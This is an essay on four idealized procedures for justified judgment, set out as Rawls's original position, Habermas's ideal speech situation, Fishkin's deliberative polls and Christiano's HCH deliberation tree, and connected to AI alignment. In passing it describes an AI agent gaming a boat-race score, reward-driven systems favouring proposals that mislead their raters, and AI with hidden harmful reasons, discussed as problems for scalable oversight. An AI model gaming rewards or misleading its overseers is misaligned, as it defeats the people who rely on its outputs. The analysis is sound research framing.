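# Four idealized procedures for justified judgment: the original position, the ideal speech situation, deliberative polling and recursive human deliberation

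## What it means to justify a judgment by the procedure that produced it

People often defend a decision by pointing to how they reached it, for example by saying that the jury heard both sides or that nobody on the committee stood to gain. Someone who proposes an idealized procedure describes a way of reaching a judgment under better conditions than ordinary ones, and treats the result as justified because the procedure produced it. The philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas and the political scientist James Fishkin each described such a procedure for questions of justice or public policy. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later described one for a different purpose, to say precisely what a person would conclude after ideal reflection.

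Suppose a country must decide how to divide its income among low-paid workers, well-paid workers and pensioners. In Rawls's original position, imagined parties who do not know which group they belong to choose the principles that will govern the country's institutions. Rawls argued that they would allow unequal incomes only where the inequality also benefits those who have least. In Habermas's ideal speech situation, everyone affected by the division may speak and question any claim, and only the better argument has force. A division would be justified if all of them could accept it in such a discussion. In Fishkin's deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information and moderated discussion, and survey them again. The result is the percentage of support for each proposal, and the participants may still disagree widely. In Christiano's deliberation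 tree, known as HCH, one person passes parts of the question, such as what pensioners need to live on, to copies of the same person, who can get help in the same way. The person then reads the copies' replies and gives an answer.

The four procedures may give different answers. If they do, knowing that each answer came from a careful procedure is not enough to decide which to accept. We also need to know how each procedure is connected to its answer being right.

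### Cakes, trials and bets

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) describes three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. In his simplest example, several people want to share a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. One person cuts the cake and must take the last piece. The cutter wants as large a piece as possible and therefore cuts equal ones. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because anyone could state the standard of fairness before the procedure begins, and the procedure is sure to meet it. He thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, where much is at stake.

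A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It too has an independent standard, since the court should convict defendants if and only if they committed the offence, but nobody knows how to write rules of evidence that always produce that result. A court can follow the law correctly and still convict an innocent person, without anyone being at fault.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for a fair outcome, and Rawls illustrates it with gambling. Three friends might start with 100 dollars each and make a series of fair bets, in which everyone bets voluntarily, no one cheats, and no bet favours either side on average. If they end the evening with 250 dollars, 50 dollars and nothing, that distribution is fair because fair bets led to it. Any other distribution reached in the same way would also have been fair.

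As these examples suggest, a person who defends a result by its procedure might mean one of two things. On a constitutive reading, the result is right because the procedure produced it, as with the bets. On an evidential reading, the procedure is good evidence that the result is right, but the right answer doesn't depend on the procedure, as with the verdict. The cake also fits the evidential reading, even though the cutting never goes wrong. We can tell the readings apart by asking whether the same result would still have been right if it had come about another way. Equal slices would be fair even if someone had cut them by accident, and a guilty verdict on a guilty person would be accurate even if the jury had tossed a coin. But someone who had stolen the 250 dollars would not hold them fairly.

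How critics can challenge a procedure depends on whether they treat it as evidence of the right answer or as constitutive, meaning that it makes the answer right. If they treat it as evidence, they can test it on cases where the answer is already known and replace it with a more reliable procedure. If they treat it as constitutive, they can object only that the participants broke the rules or that the rules were unfair to begin with.

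Rawls adopts the constitutive reading for the original position. He wants a procedure so fair that any principles the parties agree to will be just, and he writes that their choice determines the moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* connects this with an older dispute. Moral realists hold that a moral judgment is correct when it matches a moral order that exists before anyone reasons about it. Constructivists, including Rawls, start from an objective way of reasoning and count the principles it yields as correct. Rawls therefore calls his principles of justice only "most reasonable", never true, though he allows that judgments based on them can be true.

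The same commitment would lead Rawls to decline the income question as it stands. On his view, there is no answer to the abstract question of which division of a given stock among known individuals is better. We can instead judge the arrangement of institutions. If that arrangement is just, then whatever shares people end up with are also just, at least within a certain range.

### Imagined procedures and actual ones

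Rawls insists that a pure procedure makes its result fair only when people actually carry it out. Almost any distribution of money could have come out of fair bets, so if a hypothetical game were enough, a thief who left the three friends with 250 dollars, 50 dollars and nothing could defend the result by pointing to the game they might have played. This appears inconsistent with his claim that the original position is purely hypothetical and that nothing resembling it need ever take place.

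Part of the answer lies in the difference between what could happen and what would. A series of bets has many possible outcomes, whereas Rawls wanted the original position to have one. He hoped to show that his principles are the only choice consistent with a full description of the parties and their situation, by a strict deduction that he called "moral geometry". If a procedure can end in only one way, a person can work out the ending without staging the procedure, and Rawls says that anyone can do this at any time by arguing under the same restrictions as the parties. He concedes that his own reasoning falls far short of a deduction, and that it compares his principles only with a short list of traditional alternatives. The defence is therefore no stronger than the claim that the parties could not reasonably have chosen otherwise. (Whether an agreement that nobody made can bind anyone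 is a further difficulty.)

The deliberation tree is also imaginary, since nobody can fill it with copies of a living person. A deliberative poll is an event with real participants, and its organizers have to hold it to learn the result. The ideal speech situation is harder to classify, because real discussions can approximate it to different degrees.

This matters for a second use of ideals, which is to criticize actual discussions. Suppose the country's parliament holds hearings on incomes and no pensioner gets to speak. A critic can object that the hearings fell short of an ideal discussion without knowing what an ideal discussion would have concluded, because the objection requires only the list of conditions. Someone who defines the right division as whatever an ideal discussion would conclude needs the conclusion as well, which is a much stronger requirement.

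Rawls's theory supports a different kind of criticism, that of institutions. One works out principles for a society in which everyone complies with them, then judges actual societies unjust to the extent that they depart from those principles without sufficient reason. Charles Mills, a philosopher of race, objected that principles justified by their acceptance in an ideal society do not help us assess a racist one, where people neither accept nor practise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Mills and other critics must themselves rely on universal principles to say what is unjust and how badly. That reply seems right, but it shows only that critics need some standard, not that they must find it by imagining full compliance.

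### Correct results and legitimate ones

So far the word "right" has covered two properties, and a result can have one without the other. A result is correct if it is the answer that people ought to have reached. It is legitimate if a society may fairly hold its members to it, including those who think it mistaken. Langvatn (2016), in *Legitimate, but unjust; just, but illegitimate*, pieces together Rawls's scattered remarks on the difference. For Rawls, legitimacy is weaker than justice and leaves some leeway, but it also requires that the people who made the decision had the authority to make it and followed recognized procedures that are themselves sufficiently just.

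If an elected parliament follows proper procedure and sets pensions somewhat lower than justice requires, the law is unjust but legitimate. Citizens have a moral obligation to accept it, though other moral considerations may outweigh that obligation. If a general seizes power and decrees exactly the pensions that justice requires, the decree is illegitimate even though its content is just. Proper procedure would not make the parliament's law legitimate if it left pensioners to starve, because on Langvatn's reconstruction a grossly unjust outcome defeats legitimacy.

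So both readings can apply to the same procedure. A parliamentary vote may be only fallible evidence of what pensions should be and still be part of what makes the pension law legitimate. Even if a procedure often gets things wrong, that does not by itself show that its results lack authority.

Theorists disagree about how much of a decision's legitimacy comes from procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* contrasts those who look primarily to a decision's procedural features with those who look at least partly to the values it realizes. Peter (2008) takes the procedural side in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*. On this view, a democratic decision is legitimate if it comes from a process that meets certain conditions of political and epistemic fairness (roughly, fairness in how people share power and in how they form knowledge together), and its legitimacy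 does not depend on any independent standard for good outcomes.

Rawls and Habermas also disagree about what must be decided democratically. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of James Gordon Finlayson's work on the two, Rawls lets substantive moral reasoning determine the basic rights and the guaranteed social minimum, independently of any democratic process. Habermas considers this inconsistent with popular sovereignty and holds that a democratic process has to establish a legitimate order without relying on substantive moral principles. In the income example, they would disagree about whether philosophical argument could set a minimum income for pensioners or whether citizens would have to set it themselves.

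### Considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

If the original position makes principles just, we can ask what makes its own conditions the appropriate ones. Rawls writes, "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." He appeals to reflective equilibrium to defend this approach, which could otherwise look like cheating.

Reflective equilibrium starts with a person's considered judgments, meaning those made in conditions that favour good judgment. Rawls leaves out judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a more permissive view that admits any opinion. According to *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout, the person then proposes principles that explicate the judgments, looks for conflicts, and revises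 either a principle or a judgment wherever there is one.

Suppose a citizen believes that the best division of income is the one with the largest total. She compares two schemes. One gives each of three groups 10 units, or 30 in all. The other gives them 20, 12 and 1, or 33 in all, but achieves the higher total by barring a religious minority from every well-paid trade. Her principle favours the second scheme. But she is certain, after careful thought and with nothing of her own at stake, that religious intolerance is unjust. She therefore changes the principle, so that equal rights come first and the largest total matters only among schemes that respect them. In other cases, she might revise a judgment instead of a principle. If she vaguely felt that pensioners deserve less, and could find no principle she accepted that supported the feeling, she might well give it up.

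Rawls treats the description of the original position as open to revision in the same way. We adjust sometimes the conditions of the choice and sometimes our convictions, until the principles the parties would choose match our considered judgments. Even our firmest convictions are fixed only provisionally. The suspicion of cheating is therefore partly justified. The parties' rejection of religious intolerance adds little to the case against it, because a different result would have counted as a reason to redescribe the parties. The original position is more useful where people lack firm views, and Rawls gives the distribution of wealth as an example.

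The constitutive reading also needs a qualification. Within the theory, principles are just because the parties would choose them. But someone deciding whether to accept the theory checks how well those principles fit considered judgments, to test whether its author has described the parties correctly.

Rawls distinguished two forms of reflective equilibrium. In the modest form, a person considers only accounts close to the judgments he or she already holds. The ambitious form includes every possible account and every relevant philosophical argument, and could change a person's views radically. Rawls thought the ambitious form was the one that matters for moral philosophy, but doubted that anyone could reach it. He also left open whether such an equilibrium exists, whether there is only one, and whether a person's starting point affects where reflection ends.

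### Why an AI builder might want a definition

Those questions are more pressing for someone who wants to build a machine that acts on a person's behalf than for a moral philosopher, who can leave them open. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an AI agent trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. It went in circles collecting a high score and never finished the race. Gabriel distinguishes several things a designer might aim at instead of the literal instruction, including the person's intentions, the preferences revealed by their choices, and their ideal preferences.

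One way to aim at a person's ideal preferences is to describe a process of reflection and treat its outcome as the goal. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, for example, defines the value of a possible world as how good the author would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". That phrase leaves the process unspecified. An AI system may well interpret it sensibly, but the system's builder has no agreed way to tell when the system has misinterpreted it. A precise definition provides a standard, and people can look for flaws in the definition before anything depends on it.

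Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered a definition in this spirit. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a process that would identify it. Christiano did not think his proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but presented it as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restriction. In a later essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagined a function that returns the "right" answer to any question. Its owner could build a machine that queries the function for what to do and then does it. In 2016 he proposed HCH as the best way he then had of specifying a human's "enlightened judgment", but added that it had plenty of problems.

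All of these definitions start from one person's reflection. Gabriel argues that when people disagree about morality, the central task is to find fair principles they can all endorse, rather than to identify the true ones. This is closer to a demand for legitimacy than for truth, and even a precise definition of what one person would conclude does not meet it.

It is also unclear which reading Christiano intends. *Implementing our considered judgment* defines a person's considered judgment as the outcome of a process, and applies the term "reflective equilibrium" to answers that the person would leave unchanged after consulting them. Rawls used the term somewhat differently, for the fit between principles and judgments. Christiano can show that at least one such stable way of answering exists, but does not claim that it is unique. This all sounds constitutive, but he then asks whether the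 answers would be any good, and worries that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. That worry makes sense only if there is some standard outside the procedure. A chess problem plainly has one, since White either has a winning strategy or does not. It is much less clear that a question about the division of income does, and anyone who adopts the deliberation tree as a definition has to decide whether it could ever answer such a question wrongly.

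## Christiano's deliberation tree as a definition of enlightened judgment

Suppose a woman has a few days to work out what income a pensioner needs. She can read, run experiments, write programs, talk to friends and consult an oracle. She can ask the oracle any other question, such as how rents will change over the next decade, and it immediately returns her own considered judgment. That judgment is what she would have written if she had spent the same few days on rents instead, with the same tools and the same oracle.

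*Implementing our considered judgment* defines a person's enlightened judgment as the answer they would give after deliberating with the help of an oracle. The definition is circular, since the oracle's answers depend on the person's and the person's depend on the oracle's. Christiano makes this circularity precise by treating every question and answer as a computer file of at most one gigabyte. J is a function that reads a question file and immediately writes an answer file. The template person, the actual human whose judgment we want to define, receives a question Q, works on it for a few days while calling J as often as they like, and saves an answer. R[J] is the function that maps each question to the answer the person would write with J's help. Christiano holds the person and their surroundings fixed, so the same few days repeat with only Q and J changed.

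The person can always copy what J returns, so R[J] should in some sense be at least as good as J. Christiano counts J as the person's considered judgment when consulting it brings no further change, meaning that J is a fixed point of R (J = R[J]).

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he published in 2016 and reposted in 2018, Christiano describes the same idea through a man named Hugh. Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. We can replace the machine with a copy of Hugh who has a machine of his own, then replace that machine too, and so on. This produces a tree in which each node is a copy of Hugh working on one question. Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on the essay that this is a family of definitions, one for each choice of person and time limit, and that time has to stop for each node while the nodes below it work. Otherwise,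 as the research organization Ought explains in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the whole tree would have only as much time as the top node.

### Chess, and questions that are harder to divide

Christiano's clearest example is whether White can win from a given chess position. If it is White's turn, the person at that node lists White's legal moves, asks whether White wins from each resulting position, and answers "yes" if White wins from at least one. If it is Black's turn, the person lists Black's legal moves and answers "yes" only if White wins after all of them. If the game is over, the person reports the result without asking anything. If the answers for finished games are right, so are the answers one move earlier, and by induction so is the answer at the top. Someone who knows the rules but plays badly could therefore have perfect considered judgment about who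 wins.

The argument needs every chain of questions to end. Chess players can move their pieces back and forth until a position recurs, and a node's answer may then depend on itself. Christiano warns that such a loop "could be incorrectly assigned any value" when the right answer is a draw. One remedy is to state in each question how many moves remain before the game counts as drawn. This number falls with every move, so every chain ends and the questions are well-founded.

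Richard Kennaway, another commenter on the essay, doubted that much is gained even if the chain ends, since Hugh would only get the answer he would have reached alone, sooner. This is nearly true for chess, because an immortal Hugh with enough paper could go through the same positions. But the real Hugh doesn't have that much time, and the definition is meant to specify what he would conclude if he did.

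Christiano admits that most questions do not divide as neatly as chess. For a question like how best to get to the moon, he suggests a search in which the person at a node splits all possible proposals into two groups, perhaps by energy source, asks for the best proposal in each group, and compares the two replies. The person then needs only to tell reliably which of two proposals is better. The person can also ask which methods to use before starting, or carry out one step of a long calculation and ask for the result of the rest. It is much less certain that such techniques would work for pensions, because it isn't clear which small questions about pensions a person can answer as confidently as a chess player can recognize checkmate.

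### When there is exactly one answer

Christiano appeals to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one J satisfies J = R[J], provided that J may answer at random. For a single yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that the oracle returns "yes", and let f(p) be the probability that a node with access to this oracle then answers "yes". Because both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the graph of f starts at or above the diagonal line where f(p) = p and ends at or below it. If the graph has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and any such point is a fixed point.

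Brouwer's theorem extends this to many questions at once. There are only finitely many files of a gigabyte or less, so a randomized J is a finite list of probabilities. R is continuous because the person makes a limited number of calls and sees only the answers, so a tiny change in J's probabilities only slightly changes what the person is likely to write. The argument would fail if the person could read the probabilities directly, because they could then answer "yes" exactly when p is below one half, and no value of p would be stable. *Bounded oracle induction* notes that reflective oracles, a related device for programs that refer to their own oracle, rely on Kakutani's theorem, which includes Brouwer's as a special case.

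There can be more than one fixed point. The table below compares three rules a node might follow to answer a yes-or-no question when the oracle it consults is a copy of the node facing the same question. The middle columns give the probability of "yes" in a tree of limited depth, where a dummy oracle answers "no" to the nodes at the bottom.

| What each node does | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Fixed points |
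|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the oracle | 0 | 0 | 0 | Every probability from 0 to 1 |
| Contradicts the oracle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Only 1/2 |
| Copies the oracle half the time, and otherwise says "yes" with probability 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.6125 | Only 0.7 |

If every node copies the oracle, every answer satisfies the definition, and the limited tree returns whatever answer it received at the bottom. If every node contradicts the oracle, there is one fixed point, but the limited tree never approaches it because its answer flips with each added level. A node that copies half the time turns p into 0.5p + 0.35. Setting this equal to p gives 0.7, and each extra level halves the remaining distance, so the tree approaches 0.7 from any starting point. Of the three rules, only this one gives a unique and stable answer, but 0.7 is also the probability that the person would have said "yes" without any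 oracle, so such an answer may be only the opinion the person started with.

The commenter cousin_it raised the problem under the 2018 repost, saying that the process probably has many fixed points and that in one of them the people in the tree might be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. Christiano agreed that without well-founded questions there is a whole class of solutions, even once we have specified the person. He added that if one of them is bad, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer". This is a serious concession for anyone who says that an answer is right because the tree produces it. If several answers are stable, the tree does not single one out, and choosing between them requires a further standard or a restriction on how nodes may ask questions.

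### Christiano's reflective equilibrium and Rawls's

Christiano calls the condition J = R[J] a reflective equilibrium, but unlike Rawls's equilibrium, it does not involve principles. It also does not require the answers to different questions to fit together, although a careful person might use the oracle to check that they do. Rawls applies the word "considered" to the judgments a person starts from, whereas Christiano applies it to the answers the process produces.

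The two ideas of equilibrium are far apart. If a man never consults the oracle and always writes down the first thing that comes into his head, R[J] is the same whatever J is, so his snap answers are the only fixed point. They satisfy J = R[J] even though he has not reflected at all, and Rawls would have set many of them aside at the start. Rawls left open whether his kind of equilibrium exists, while Christiano can prove that his own does, partly because he requires much less of it.

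*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* makes a criticism that applies to both. It lists reflective equilibrium and some of Christiano's designs among ideas that supply their own test of when to stop. Someone revising their moral views, for example, stops when they no longer feel any urge to change them. With a test like that, an error in the initial setup is likely to stop the process in the wrong place, and nothing inside the process will reveal it. The man with the snap answers shows that this can happen to the deliberation tree, but not that it would happen to a person who used the oracle well.

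### What the definition has in its favour

Christiano's definition specifies the person, the time, the tools and the form of the answer, which a bare appeal to idealized reflection leaves open. If the questions are also well-founded, each one has a definite answer, or a definite probability for each possible answer, even though nobody can find it by building the tree.

Part of the definition can also be carried out in practice. Anyone who had a working J could compute R[J] for a particular question by giving the person a few days to work on it with J's help. So if an engineer claims that a program captures a woman's considered judgment, she can pick a question, work on it with the program's help, and see whether she reaches the same answer the program did. She couldn't test a claim about what she would believe after ten thousand years of thought this way. The test can reveal that a program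 fails to match her judgment, but it cannot show that her judgment is good.

Christiano is optimistic mainly because the person could examine their own reasoning so closely. *Implementing our considered judgment* suggests that before each step a node could ask whether the step might introduce an error. Nodes could repeat a comparison in several different ways, or ask whether reading a certain answer would lead to a mistake. They could also divide the work so finely that no node had to do anything difficult. Real people rarely check themselves so thoroughly because it takes too long, but time doesn't limit the number of checks in the tree.

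Thought alone cannot supply missing facts, such as exactly how much Mars weighs. Christiano doubts that this matters much for a machine that asks what it should do, because if a decision depends on an unknown fact, the right answer may be to run an experiment. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* similarly argues that, to guide an AI system's actions, the process of reflection needs to be only as wise as the system, because consequences that the system cannot foresee cannot affect its choices.

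But a system may know things that the person does not. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over humans probably comes less from computation than from knowing facts about the universe that humans have not learned, and that research on supervising such systems should therefore centre on learning. Suppose a system has learned from millions of household budgets that a certain pension scheme drives people into debt. The tree may approve the scheme, or ask for an experiment whose result the system could already predict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes the missing knowledge in its ideal. It says we could rule out a system having harmful reasons of its own if we knew everything it "knew" when it produced an output and always endorsed outputs correctly. Adding more copies of the same person to the tree would not by itself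 meet the first condition.

### The four-year-old

Christiano doubts that the oracle would improve a four-year-old's views on political economy, and he extends this doubt to adults. With only a few seconds per question, an adult's considered judgment would not be reasonable either. A wiser version of ourselves might see our use of the oracle the same way, concluding that the process was fine but that we were not smart enough to carry it out.

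He replies that there may be a threshold, which he calls universality, and that adults given a few days may be above it. Adults know to ask how they should approach a question, and they have time to use the answer. The threshold seems clear to him in chess, since a four-year-old would still play terribly with the oracle's help and an adult would probably play perfectly. Even if there is no threshold, he thinks our considered judgment would probably be much wiser than we are.

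Ought gives some support to the idea of a threshold. If nodes can divide up tasks and pass pointers, which are labels that let a node handle a long document without reading it, then together they can carry out any computation. Each node only needs to follow one simple rule, which most adults could do but most four-year-olds could not. But the result concerns what a tree could compute given the right program. The template person also has to choose that program, and nobody knows what the right one is for political economy.

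In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and can ask ten questions. That makes about 1.1 billion nodes, or three million years of work. Christiano guessed that with pointers such a tree could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he said that this depends on the person and is hard to know, and that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it objected that a day is not long enough even to become fluent in calculus. The objection has some force because no node ever studies for more than a day, so the understanding that a physicist builds up over years would have to exist in the arrangement of the questions rather than in any single node.

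### The answer that spreads like a virus

Christiano also worries about an answer V that leads anyone who reads it to answer their own question with V. If the oracle returns V for every question, every node returns V, so J = R[J] holds and V is the person's considered judgment about everything.

He considers this extreme case unlikely. A person can answer some questions directly, without reading anything dangerous, and there may be no text with such an effect. He is more concerned about milder versions, in which a misleading answer spreads through related questions without copying itself exactly. One of his search techniques shows how a fixed point could make this worse. A node looking for the best pension scheme thinks of a candidate, asks the oracle the same question it is working on, and keeps whichever scheme looks better. Suppose the node has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the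 best scheme on its own. It misses the best scheme only if the oracle does too, so its chance of missing is 0.999999 times the oracle's. At a fixed point the two chances are equal, so both must be zero, and the node is certain to find the best scheme. A tree of limited depth would need about 700,000 levels for an even chance of finding it.

Christiano describes this approach as dangerous. The "best" scheme here is the one that looks best to a node. If a proposal would beat every honest rival by misleading its readers, and a node has any chance of writing it, the same calculation makes it certain to win.

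His main reply is again scrutiny, which he expects would catch every plausible failure of this kind if it were careful enough. If it would not, he says, we should concentrate on well-founded questions, which remove the hidden search that a fixed point performs. A bad answer could then no longer support itself, because some node would have to write it first, and it could reach only the nodes above. Ordinary mistakes also travel upward, and Ought observes that a wrong reply from one node can spoil the final answer if the nodes that use it are not careful. Ought adds that some failures may go unnoticed because no node sees the whole picture.

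Christiano compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where success depends on whether the checks remove more errors than they add. Suppose a result depends on 1,000 steps and each node errs 1% of the time. Without checks, the chance of an error-free result is about 1 in 23,000. If three nodes carry out each step and the majority decides, the chance rises to about 74%, but only if their errors are independent. Copies of the same person may well make the same mistake, so Christiano's confidence in scrutiny depends on how differently the copies can approach a question.

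### Versions that someone could build

Nobody can build the tree, and Christiano has proposed several substitutes. *Implementing our considered judgment* assumes a very good prediction program and a log in which each question comes just before the person's answer. To evaluate J on a new question, the machine adds the question to the log and predicts the next entry. Usually it returns only the prediction, but 1% of the time it also chooses a training question. The person answers that question over a few days, using the predictor in place of the oracle, and the machine records the result. If the predictions are perfect, each one matches what the person would write with the help of the predictions, so J = R[J].

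The first version of this scheme drew its training questions at random, which caused trouble when predictions were imperfect. Almost every random file is gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question that makes sense. The person might also behave oddly on seeing that 100,000 coin flips had produced a sensible question about scientific method. To solve this, Christiano proposed training the predictor to guess which questions come up while the person is working, and drawing the training questions from those guesses.

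*Humans Consulting HCH* names three versions. HCHᴾ is a program P's prediction of what the person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P's prediction of what the ideal tree would say should be more accurate but is harder to obtain. Max-HCHᴬ uses reward instead of prediction, with a learning program A searching for the output the person would rate highest after consulting max-HCHᴬ. In the market version, traders bet on what the person will say after consulting the market.

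None of these can be more capable than the program or the traders inside it. Christiano's intuition was that the reward-based version could probably match its program's capability and that the other two probably could not. In another version of *Humans consulting HCH*, he describes those two as "much dicier". The reward-based version can find ideas the person would never have thought of, but it searches for whatever the person will rate highly, which brings back the problem of proposals that only look good. Christiano thought a more guarded person would be more likely to get a system that reflects their interests, but also a less capable one. He left open whether a prudent person could get a system that is capable and also reflects their interests.

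Another variant, strong HCH, changes how the nodes communicate. In the basic tree, a node asks a copy a question, receives a reply, and cannot follow up. According to Ought, strong HCH introduced follow-up messages, so a node can ask a copy what it meant, or return to an earlier point in their exchange and ask something else. This should reduce misunderstandings, although both parties are still copies of the same person.

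### Human judgment as the oracle

Recent theoretical work on AI debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, uses many of the same parts but arranges them differently. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) represents human judgment as an oracle O, which answers a particular question "yes" or "no" in a single step. A machine M represents a plan written in ordinary language and consults O as it runs. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same framework and writes Mᴼ(x) for the result of running M on a question x. The aim in both papers is to find forms of debate that can settle a wide range of problems with very little human judgment.

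In Christiano's definition, the person consults an oracle that already holds their finished judgment, while in debate theory the person is the oracle, O, and answers small questions as a plan, M, raises them. Since O does not depend on what M concludes, the definition is not circular, and a plan that runs to completion has exactly one result. The drawback is that someone has to provide the plan, whereas in the deliberation tree the person at each node decides how to divide their question.

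*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier work that sets up a task in this way and treats the human judgments as defining what is correct. This combines the two readings of a procedure, because people's replies to the small questions make an answer right, while the debate is only evidence of what that answer is. The debate can therefore go wrong even if the replies cannot. Christiano's early essay did not separate these roles. Separating them lets a critic of a proposed pension scheme ask both whether the debate found what the plan and the replies imply and whether people's replies to small questions about pensions should settle the matter.

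## Rawls's original position

Rawls wanted people to choose principles of justice without knowing their own situation, because they could exploit that knowledge. The woman copied in Christiano's tree, by contrast, brings her job, her family and her opinions about pensions to each question. Rawls illustrates this kind of exploitation with an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist, have to divide up the evenings on which they play. Matthew would rather they both played at once than that neither did, while Luke would rather neither played. Matthew therefore loses less if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's analysis gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls objects that being able to make a stronger threat does not make a person's claim more just.

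John Locke's social contract has a similar problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*. Locke's parties know their own wealth, sex and talents. Most of them could rationally give up their equal political rights to gain the benefits of living under a government, which would lead to a state where only men with enough property can vote.

### What the parties know and want

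The parties in the original position choose principles for what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social institutions. The veil of ignorance hides each party's class, talents, strength and intelligence. It also hides what they value in life, how much they dislike risk, which generation they belong to, and how rich their society is. They still know general facts about economics, politics and psychology. They also know that resources are moderately scarce and that people will make conflicting claims on them, which is why a society needs principles of justice.

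The parties in the original position do not know their own aims, so they cannot tell which society would suit them. Rawls therefore introduces primary goods, which any rational person is presumed to want whatever else they want. These are chiefly rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, along with the social bases of self-respect. Each party tries to secure as much of these goods as possible. A party who turns out to be a monk with no use for money would not be harmed by a larger share, because nobody would force him to accept it.

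Rawls also makes the parties mutually disinterested, meaning they take no interest in one another's interests. They need not be selfish. A party's aims may turn out to be religious or charitable, but she cannot assume that anyone else shares them. Rawls argues that, behind the veil, pursuing one's own interests has much the same effect as benevolence, because someone who might turn out to be a pensioner has to consider what happens to pensioners. If he had made the parties benevolent and fully informed, he would have had to say how strong their benevolence was, and he thought the problem would then be too complicated to solve. He also assumes that they feel no envy, so none of them would accept less merely to stop others having more.

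### The terms of the agreement

Rawls gives the parties a short list of conceptions of justice. Ideally they would consider every possible conception, but he sees no way to guarantee that the best one would occur to them. The list includes his own principles, two forms of utilitarianism, the view that society should promote human excellence, and several mixtures, such as equal liberties combined with the highest average welfare above a guaranteed minimum. The parties compare the options in pairs and must agree unanimously on the best. Rawls calls using a short list an unsatisfactory way to proceed and accepts that a different list would generally need a different argument.

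Unanimity is easier to reach than it sounds. The parties have the same information and reason in the same way, so an argument that convinces one convinces all. Nobody can bargain, because nobody knows which principles would favour them. Rawls imagines a referee who carries proposals between the parties, then points out that they do not need one, since we can view the whole agreement from the standpoint of one person picked at random. (Critics have asked whether it is then an agreement at all.)

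Rawls sets five conditions on the principles themselves. They must be general, which rules out "everyone is to serve Pericles" because it contains a name, and universal, meaning they hold for everyone. They must also rank conflicting claims. "Everyone may pursue their own interests as they please" does not rank them, and Rawls treats it as what the parties would be left with if they could not agree.

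The remaining conditions, publicity and finality, do more to support his conclusion. Publicity means that everyone will know the principles and know that others accept them, so the parties have to consider how people would feel about living under such shared principles. Finality means that there is no higher standard to appeal to. The agreement is also permanent, so nobody can reopen it after learning that they came off badly. The parties must therefore avoid promises they might be unable to keep, a consideration Rawls calls the strains of commitment.

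### The two principles

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone else can have too. The basic liberties include voting and holding office, freedom of speech and conscience, personal property, and protection from arbitrary arrest, but not unlimited freedom of contract or a right to own factories.

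The other principle governs social and economic inequalities and has two parts. Fair equality of opportunity requires that positions be open to all on fair terms. The difference principle requires that inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, after the society has saved a just amount for later generations. Liberty takes priority over opportunity, and opportunity over the difference principle. For example, the principles forbid a government to give citizens higher incomes in exchange for their right to vote, as long as the society can secure equal liberties.

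The simplest argument for these principles starts from equal shares. A party has no reason to expect more than an equal share of primary goods or to accept less. Suppose strict equality would give everyone an income of 7, partly because few people would train for difficult jobs, while a different economy would give three equally large groups 8, 10 and 12. Everyone would gain from the change, and since the parties feel no envy, none would object. If a third economy offered 6, 12 and 21, the people with 6 would be worse off than under equality and could refuse. Rawls says that those who gain least have "so to speak, a veto", and this leads to the difference principle.

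### Choosing by the worst outcome

Rawls also compares the parties' choice to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. A person who follows it designs a society as if an enemy were going to assign her place in it. Rawls thinks the parties' situation makes similar caution reasonable, even though they have no such enemy.

The table shows three possible economies, including the two just described. Each number is the lifetime income of a typical member of one of three equally large groups, and it stands in for primary goods in general. Basic liberties and opportunities are the same in all three economies.

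| Economy | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group | Average income | Average square root of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 3.35 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 3.15 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 3.50 |

The maximin rule selects B, where the worst-off group has 8. Anyone who wants the highest average income picks A. If no group may fall below 5, A is ruled out, and C has a higher average than B.

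The parties choose principles, not economies, but they can work out which economy each principle would lead to. If these were the only economies available, the average principle would lead to A, where the worst outcome is 2; the average principle with a floor of 5 would lead to C, where the worst outcome is 6; and the difference principle would lead to B, where the worst outcome is 8. A party who follows maximin therefore chooses the difference principle.

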